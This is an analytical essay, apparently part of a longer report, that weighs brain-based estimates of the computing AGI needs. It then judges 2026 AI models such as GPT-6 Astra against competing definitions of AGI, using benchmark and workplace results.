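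Damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy can have different effects from the same damage in adulthood. In 1999, Damasio's group described two young adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both did reasonably well on standard cognitive tests, but they behaved badly towards other people and reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. Patients injured as adults usually still know the rules they break, whereas these two seemed never to have learned them. This fits the idea that children need emotional signals to learn some things, although the prefrontal cortex has many functions other than linking situations to bodily reactions.

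People who have been paralysed all their lives also provide evidence about development. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives the example of the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia from birth and became an acclaimed author and poet. But he presumably felt hunger, pain and affection as other children do, so his case can't show whether those feelings were necessary for his development.

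### Which drives a machine would need

Byrnes argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem keep an animal alive and also send the rewards that train the rest of its brain. Humans and squirrels have a broadly similar cortex, but a squirrel's brain rewards it for burying nuts, while a human's brain rewards winning other people's respect. A machine has no use for the circuit in these small regions that controls breathing, but it might still need rewards to learn. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

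Byrnes sorts the brain's innate drives by whether general intelligence depends on them. He is most confident that a machine would need curiosity. His example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program that starts by moving at random and learns only from points almost never scores, so it has little to learn from. Programs got much further once researchers also rewarded them for finding things new or hard to predict.

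He thinks a machine would need this built-in curiosity only at the start, before it has learned that new information helps. An experienced AI trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because it had already learned this.

A machine driven only by curiosity might not learn anything useful. Byrnes imagines one that spends eternity finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people. He therefore suspects that a machine would also need an innate tendency to pay attention to certain things, such as human speech. Newborn babies seem to have such a tendency, since they turn towards faces and voices before they can know what either is.

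Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require drives such as hunger, pain, disgust, the fear of spiders, love, guilt or the sense of fairness. The only social drive he thinks a machine might need to be intelligent is a tendency to attend to people. He points out that people with autism, people with schizophrenia, capable sociopaths and a woman who lacks an amygdala all have general intelligence, though their social feelings are very different. He would still like AI to have some human social feelings for safety, because he expects an AI without them to be indifferent to human welfare.

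This argument has the same weakness as the evidence from neurological patients. Byrnes accepts that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. Human variety shows that a mind doesn't need the usual mixture of social drives, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop without any.

Curiosity could come from the cortex itself, which might seek out whatever it predicts badly. Byrnes replies that a cortex can reduce its errors without any motivation to do so, and that some circuit still has to turn surprise into a reward. He places that circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus but admits that the boundary is partly arbitrary. The circuit's location in people hardly matters for a machine, as long as engineers can build such a circuit.

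A deeper disagreement is over whether the cortex has to learn almost everything, as Byrnes believes. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject this view because they think evolution gave the cortex specialised abilities. If they are right, the makers of a brain-like machine would have to supply those abilities or find a way for the machine to learn them, in addition to giving it a learning program and a few drives.

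Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, puts more emphasis on how rewards guide learning. In the magazine Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered building networks and correcting their errors but have neglected the question of what to reward. Survival could not be the only reward, because an animal cannot learn from its own death. Evolution instead produced many smaller rewards, including some for play and exploration, which benefit the animal later.

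Marblestone is mainly interested in how simple circuits can respond to complicated ideas. Suppose he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. The shame comes partly from innate circuits, which have no concept of a scientist. As a solution, Byrnes proposes "thought assessors", parts of the learning regions that predict what the innate circuits are about to do. An assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before a reaction such as shame, and in time those thoughts can trigger the reaction themselves.

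Songbirds offer some support for this. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which help to signal reward, respond differently depending on whether a note is closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these responses. The reward therefore depends on both a learned memory and the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory's details are far from proven.

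Marblestone thinks any brain-like AGI would need at least a simple set of innate drives, and something like thought assessors for those drives to respond to learned ideas. He also raises the main objection, that AGI may not have to be brain-like. The design behind large language models owes little to the brain, and many AI researchers think that large enough models could become generally intelligent without learning continuously or having an explicit model of the world built in. Marblestone accepts that if they are right, Byrnes's theory would be of little help in making such models safe.

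Language models also show how training can serve some functions of a drive without anything like hunger. Developers first train a model to predict text. The model doesn't need curiosity to find this material, because the developers choose it and curious people wrote it. The developers can then train the model further with rewards they choose, such as a reward for solving a problem correctly.

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are AGI. He points out that they can't found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, and that they couldn't have invented language as humans did. Very few people could build such a company, and developing language took whole societies, so a machine could fail both tests and still match a well-educated adult.

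Even the brain-like machine Byrnes has in mind would need little that resembles bodily regulation. He thinks hormones could be simulated in software if they turned out to matter. He suggests that engineers could draw a machine's attention to speech using only a program that tells speech from other sounds, which they already know how to build. He is less sure how hard the complete set of drives would be to get right. He thinks a competent researcher might manage it after a couple of attempts or might find it extremely difficult.

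## Whether the brain's division of labour changes how much computing AGI needs

Turing was among the first to suggest that a thinking machine would need much less than a whole brain. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, favoured the lower figures and believed that only a very small fraction of the capacity was used for the higher types of thinking. He expected $10^9$ bits, about half the contents of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to be enough for his imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man".

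Turing thought that most of the brain's remaining capacity held visual memories, and he didn't mention the regulation of the body. Cognitive definitions of AGI usually require a machine to see, so people who adopt them can't leave out much of the capacity used for vision. Turing's goal was also modest. He predicted that by about 2000, a computer with $10^9$ bits of storage would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation.

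The size of the reduction depends on the starting figure. Going from $10^{10}$ to $10^9$ bits leaves out 90% of the brain's capacity, while going from $10^{15}$ to $10^9$ leaves out all but a millionth. The estimates for the whole brain differed by a factor of 100,000, so uncertainty about the total mattered far more than a 90% reduction. Uncertainty about the total is also the larger problem in modern estimates of the brain's computing speed.

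### How much people remember

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on how well people recalled text, pictures and other material to estimate that they store about two bits a second. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this comes to about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes, which matches Turing's guess. But Landauer measured what people can show they remember, which may leave out much of what they need to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend in poor light.

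The brain seems to have room for far more than Landauer's estimate. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* gives an upper bound based on about $10^{14}$ synapses, each storing about 5 bits. Multiplying the two gives $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or 500,000 times that estimate.

The brain could need many synapses to store a little information, even in regions that have nothing to do with digestion or blood pressure, so running the body may not account for all of the difference. Byrnes gives an example from vision. Hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex each process a different part of the scene, and he thinks each has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A computer program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

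### Ten bits a second

People's behaviour also involves little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits a second, whether typing, playing a video game or memorising cards. An expert typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A champion memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 12 bits a second.

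The figures for individual tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. Streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024). One eye takes in even more, about 1.6 billion bits a second, because it has about 6 million colour-detecting cells that can each transmit about 270 bits a second.

These figures count only information that affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a different key changes what a typist writes, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The brain's adjustments to the typist's heartbeat don't count either, so the figure of 10 bits a second can't show what share of the brain regulates the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such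 as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

The brain could do a lot of computing even if behaviour conveys little information per second. A chess player who chooses one of 35 legal moves conveys only about five bits of information, but finding the best move can take an enormous amount of calculation.

Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner" brain, which handles the few bits needed to control behaviour. They see plausible reasons for the outer brain to have so many neurons, but not for the inner brain. Until someone explains what the inner brain's billions of neurons do, it is risky to assume that a machine could think without an equivalent.

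### How researchers estimate the brain's computing

Researchers usually compare brains and computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Neurons don't do arithmetic in this form, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work.

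Moravec started with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the brain. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and movement, and estimated that a computer could do this with $10^9$ calculations a second. He then scaled this up to the whole brain and got about $10^{14}$ calculations a second.

Both steps are uncertain. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. The brain is between 1,000 and 1 million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by those factors gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second for the brain.

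The most thorough attempt is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He relied most on a method that counts signals between neurons:

1. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses.
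2. A signal reaches each synapse between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Neurons can fire much faster, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for them all to do so.
3. Multiplying these gives between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals a second.
4. Each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to model. One FLOP would be enough if a signal simply raised or lowered the next neuron's voltage by a certain amount. The rest allows for complications.

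The result is between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to determine whether neurons fire, which falls in the same range. He thinks the computation for learning probably does too, but is less sure.

His other methods are less direct. One, like Moravec's, scales up from artificial networks that do part of the brain's work. Scaling up from networks that recognise images gives estimates of between $10^{13}$ and $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while using detailed models of the retina gives between $10^{16}$ and $10^{20}$. Another method uses Rolf Landauer's physical limit on how little energy a computer can use to erase a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ ordinary FLOP/s. The last compares how quickly brains and computers move information, but Carlsmith examined it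 only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He saw an under 10% chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. He called the numbers "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and warned that this software might be very hard to create.

### Taking away the body's share

Carlsmith's estimate could perhaps be lowered. He wanted to know how much computing a machine would need for cognitive tasks, and excluded tasks that only a biological brain has to do. But his main method counts every neuron and synapse, including those that control breathing and hormones. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter similarly suggested that the brain might use some of its resources for maintenance that computers don't have to do.

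The table starts with $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and shows what would remain if different shares of the brain's computing served only the body.

| Share discarded | Computing left (FLOP/s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{15}$ | None |
| 50% | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | 2 times |
| 90% | $10^{14}$ | 10 times |
| 99% | $10^{13}$ | 100 times |

Discarding 90% of the brain reduces the estimate by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate itself. Carlsmith's range runs from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, a factor of 10,000. A 90% reduction would shift the range to between $10^{12}$ and $10^{16}$, which still overlaps with most of the original. Even a 99% reduction would only lower the central estimate to the bottom of the original range.

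Hardware improvements have had a larger effect than a 90% reduction in the computing needed would. When Carlsmith was writing, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, which AI companies were using in 2025 and 2026, can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$. A single B200 exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate without any such reduction, although it costs more than the older chip.

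The anatomical evidence doesn't support a discount as large as 90% for bodily regulation. Discarding the whole brainstem, diencephalon and striatum would leave about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s if computing were proportional to the number of neurons, or $9.2 \times 10^{14}$ if it were proportional to mass. A machine couldn't do without the cortical networks that help regulate the body, because it would need their other functions.

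### Copying only the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the brain research company Numenta, proposes a much larger cut. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the makers of intelligent machines should copy the neocortex, which is most of the human cortex, and leave out most of the older parts of the brain. He thinks the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar units called cortical columns, which all learn in much the same way. The older regions produce drives such as hunger and fear, which he sees no reason to give a machine.

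Hawkins doesn't think a copy of the neocortex would be enough on its own. It would need movable sensors, because he believes the cortex learns by moving through the world. It would also need some basic built-in movements and goals chosen by its designers. His proposal therefore fits the view that AGI needs perception and movement but not a living body.

How much computing this would save depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses, mainly because of the cerebellum. It contains most of the brain's neurons, but nearly all of these are granule cells, which have very few connections. The AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates that each granule cell receives only about five synapses, compared with at least 1,000 for a typical neuron in the cortex. The cerebellum also has about 15 million much larger neurons, called Purkinje cells, which receive tens of thousands of synapses each. In total,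 he estimates that the cerebellum has between 0.5 and 1 trillion synapses and the cortex about 16 trillion.

The table applies these figures to everything outside the cortex. It assumes that neurons in the brainstem, diencephalon and striatum receive 1,000 synapses each.

| If computing is proportional to | Share outside the cortex | Left from $10^{15}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 18% | $8.2 \times 10^{14}$ |
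| Neurons | 81% | $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Synapses | 7–10% | About $9 \times 10^{14}$ |

Estimates of the brain's computing can reasonably count either neurons or synapses. In the summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions. If the figure is near 100, most of the brain's computing happens at synapses, and leaving out the cerebellum saves little. If it is near 1 million, the neurons themselves may do most of the computing, and leaving out the cerebellum could save almost 80% of the computing.

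To justify a 90% reduction in the computing AGI needs, one would have to measure the brain by neuron count, exclude everything outside the cortex and then exclude about half of the cortex as well. Millidge estimates that vision takes up about 30% of the cortex and hearing about 7%, so excluding both would leave the machine blind and deaf and still not be enough.

### When a small program does the work of a large region

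Millidge also compared brain regions with AI models by treating each synapse as equivalent to one parameter, a number that a model adjusts during training. On this basis, he estimated that the brain's language areas have 400 to 700 billion parameters, similar to the largest language models of 2022, and that the whole brain has 10 to 30 trillion.

The comparison worked much less well for hearing. Millidge estimated that the auditory cortex has between 700 billion and 1 trillion parameters. OpenAI's Whisper, a program that transcribes speech almost as well as people do, has only about 1.2 billion by his count. The brain may process sound inefficiently, or the auditory cortex may do much more than transcribe speech, as it surely does when someone listens to music or works out where a noise came from. Either way, the size of a brain region is a poor guide to how large a program must be to do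 one of that region's jobs.

Byrnes accepts that the brain does some things AGI wouldn't need to do, such as processing smells, but thinks that leaving these out would cut the computing needed by "a factor of 2 or something". He expects a much larger reduction, perhaps a factor of 100, from programming a computer to do what neurons achieve without simulating the neurons themselves.

One of his examples is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC, 1,000 times as fast, to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly. But in the 1990s, people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that copied the console less exactly. Most of the extra computing reproduced details that made little difference to the player.

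Byrnes considers $10^{14}$ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for running a human-level AGI, once researchers know how to build one efficiently. He uses lower figures than Carlsmith for both the number of synapses and the computing needed for each signal. His limit happens to equal a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, but he doesn't reach it by assuming that 90% of the brain runs the body.

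Other researchers think Byrnes's estimate is far too low. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, estimates that each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, mainly because of the complicated chemical changes involved in learning. With $10^{14}$ synapses, that would come to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. His estimate is 1,000 times Byrnes's because they disagree about what a synapse does, not about how much of the brain serves the body.

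### Memory

A computer also needs enough memory to store what it knows. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do enough operations to run a brain-sized neural network, but would have less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could together run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

If each of $10^{14}$ synapses needed one byte, the network would fill 100 terabytes. A 90% reduction would bring this down to 10 terabytes, a real saving on chips. But Byrnes suspects that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, which is 10,000 times less than 100 terabytes. He later considered a figure of 100 gigabytes and thought it made little difference to his conclusions.

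Byrnes bases his estimate partly on language models. He guesses that about 10% of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that a computer could compress what one person knows of this into about a gigabyte. Critics reply that this assumes a language model already has everything people need to use language well. Spare capacity might also help the brain learn from fewer examples, so a compressed copy of its knowledge might not learn as well.

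A factor of ten matters most for whether AGI could run on ordinary equipment. Byrnes's example is a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which can do about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. A machine that needed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would take about a dozen of these cards, while one that needed $10^{14}$ would take one or two. Governments would find it much harder to control AGI if a single household computer could run it. But they couldn't determine whether one could by discounting the parts of the brain that run the body, because the other uncertainties are much larger.

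### Whether brains are a guide to other machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects to using the brain to predict how much computing AGI will need. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain can use a very different amount of any resource, including computing. If he is right, subtracting the computing the brain uses to run the body is pointless, because the brain's total doesn't show how much a machine needs.

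His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to forecast when companies could afford to train AI that could transform the world. She used several "biological anchors", which are estimates of how much computing nature took to produce human intelligence. The lowest was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about $10^{24}$ FLOP. The highest was the computing that all our ancestors' nervous systems did since neurons evolved, about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Most of her other anchors were estimates of the computing needed to train an artificial network about as powerful as a brain.

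Cotra took Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to $10^{16}$ for an AI system, since the first such systems might be less efficient than the brain. This tenfold increase would exactly cancel a 90% reduction made to exclude the computing that the brain devotes to the body.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to set limits on when AI might arrive, not to predict the year. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error. If companies could afford to repeat all the computing this required, they could probably produce intelligence too, even if they understood little about how it works. AGI might arrive much sooner if someone found a better method.

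Carlsmith makes a similar distinction with the example of an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to bridge that river, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, researchers can use the brain to estimate how much computing is enough for general intelligence, but not the minimum.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the claim that AGI *needs* as much computing as a brain. It is weaker against the claim that a certain amount would be enough, although that claim also depends on finding the right software. Leaving out the computing that the brain uses to run the body can lower the estimate of how much would be enough, but it can't show that AGI needs at least that much.

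Cannell thinks machines will have to resemble brains more closely than Yudkowsky expects. He estimates that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the physical limits on energy efficiency for its size, and argues that if brains are efficient enough, economical AI will have to work like them. But a brain can use energy efficiently even if its calculations are poorly chosen, and a machine doesn't need to use as little energy as an animal. Byrnes calculates that a computer using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity.

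### Running a model and training it

The computing needed to run an AI model is measured per second, while the computing needed to train it, usually before anyone uses it, is measured as a total. The brain estimates of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s apply to running a model, so they can't be compared directly with the total needed to train one.

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish the figures needed to calculate either amount, but some developers of open models do. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A model does about two operations per active parameter, so each token takes about $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of Kimi K2 uses about $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, less than a third of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's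 range. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, uses the same number of parameters for each token.

The leading closed models may use much more computing than Kimi K2, but even 30 times as much would be only about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s per copy. Long documents increase the computing needed, and companies often run many copies at once. Running 1,000 copies of Kimi K2 would take about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, three times Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain.

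Training takes much more computation, about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, also released in 2025.

A brain that did $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would do about $10^{24}$ FLOP in its first 30 years, or about a billion seconds. By that estimate, Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computing. If 90% of the brain's computing served only the body, the rest would come to $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the ratio would rise to 5,000. Excluding the body's share makes human-level AI look like it needs less computing to run, but it also makes current training methods look less efficient compared with human learning.

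Using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime has not been enough by itself to produce AGI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 20 times the lifetime figure, yet *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 a score of only 27%. GPT-4's developers lacked methods as good as the brain's for learning from experience.

AI models also learn from far more text than people do. Millidge calculates that someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. Kimi K2's training material was roughly 1,500 times as large. Moonshot used as much computing to train the model as it would need to run one copy at 50 tokens a second for about 30,000 years. A person's brain does about as much computing in 20 years of growing up as in 20 years of work. But a company has to train a model only once and can then make as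 many copies as its chips can run, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

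## What the AI systems of 2026 show under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he predicted that people would date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

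The AGI Society found no definition of AGI, test for it or threshold in either man's statement. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now expected most people's threshold to fall at the model before Astra, at Astra itself or at the next one.

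According to TechSpot, Huang had already declared once in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported that after the second declaration, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does have one, since he sells the chips, but that is a reason to check his claim rather than reject it, and checking it requires choosing a definition of AGI.

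### Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while an adapter for OpenAI's models also kept its earlier reasoning and a condensed version of long conversations. Keeping more of its earlier work raised Astra's score much more than reasoning for longer did. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, and at most 62.7% without it.

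Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold increase in about two months.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

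But the measure counts only moves, not how much computing a model does between them or how much it learned before the test. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a game. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed models from three companies above 97%, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, so the test no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

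### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a job, the tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders judged the work by the standard Epoch expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reports that the top two models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met about 65% of the criteria on average.

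In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

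These results show how poorly benchmark scores can predict performance at work. Epoch hires people who are good at this work, and most well-educated adults would probably fall short of its standard too, so the results don't show that the models are below human level in general.

### Everything a person can do

Astra doesn't meet the standard that includes physical skills, because it has no body. An engineer could connect it to a robot, but there is little evidence that any robot can yet do housework in unfamiliar homes.

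Much of the work on Nilsson's list of occupations needs no robot, and AI models have improved quickly at it from a low base. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but they would have to succeed at several times that rate before a supporter of Nilsson's test could say that AI does most jobs of even this kind.

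### Cognitive abilities alone

The September claims are most likely to hold under the cognitive view. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses an even narrower standard, under which an AGI matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. He finds Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard. He says its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

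Astra has also improved at ordinary computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Astra's total score on the ten domains that Hendrycks and his co-authors defined would depend heavily on memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. When an interviewer suggested that AGI would be a model that learns continuously, Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in its parameters or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and his co-authors would call the scratchpad a workaround.

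The ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support to Hendrycks. Astra scored more than a third lower when it had to rely on its own notes than when it had fuller access to its earlier work. Better notes might close that gap, as Brockman expects. But the games are short, while a person in a new job has to remember things for months.

Burnell and colleagues set a stricter standard, since one weak faculty counts against a system. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests weak metacognition. But Epoch didn't compare the models with a representative sample of adults, and people often overrate their own work too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be very surprised if Astra had no trouble with things an eight-year-old finds trivial. If he is right, Astra could do very well on an average of many abilities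 but still fail a standard that sets a minimum for each.

### The argument in Nature

Seven months before Astra, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human level. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) compare AI with individual people, not with everything humanity can do. They don't require a machine to be good at every subject, because no person is.

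The commentary sorts the evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about it for the university. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. Researchers at the same university found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second level is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal in an academic olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and said that few people ever reach the third.

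They answer several objections by pointing to people with the same limitation. They compare models' invented facts to people's false memories, and models' lack of a body to Stephen Hawking's reliance on text and synthetic speech for almost all his work. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they could excuse a system that had all of these weaknesses at once, even though no ordinary person has them all.

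Nature published two replies. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of one reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of general intelligence. Developers increasingly train models on the tests or very similar material, and the models then do worse in situations that differ only slightly. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason as people do.

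Their best example is a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This difference matters even to someone who doesn't care how a machine works inside, because being confident without good evidence is a fault in performance.

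Quattrociocchi and his co-authors are less convincing on the history. They cite Legg and Hutter as a source of the original standard, but Legg and Hutter judged intelligence only by results, and Gubrud's earlier definition was about doing human work. The reply is also out of date. It played down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some were obscure, but AI has since solved much more famous ones.

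In *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as black boxes and judging both by their outputs. He argues that engineers already know that a model's behaviour comes from statistical training to predict the next token, so he sees no need to add intelligence as an explanation. In his view, researchers could establish AGI only by finding behaviour that this mechanism couldn't fully explain.

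That condition is too strong. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. Knowing how engineers trained a model also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, says researchers have no detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

### Generality without a human standard

Universal intelligence has no threshold, so under that definition Huang's announcement is neither true nor false. Researchers could only compare Astra's score with those of other systems.

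ARC-AGI-3 resembles a small version of Legg and Hutter's set-up, in which an agent enters unfamiliar environments and has to discover what brings success. But the test still uses a human standard, because its designers kept only games that people can solve using basic ideas they already have. A machine could do well on these games and badly in environments that no human would think to build.

The two harness scores also illustrate Bennett's objection to measuring software by itself. The model was the same in both cases, but the equipment that connected it to the game changed. By Bennett's reasoning, 62.7% and 99.9% each measure the intelligence of a whole system rather than that of Astra alone.

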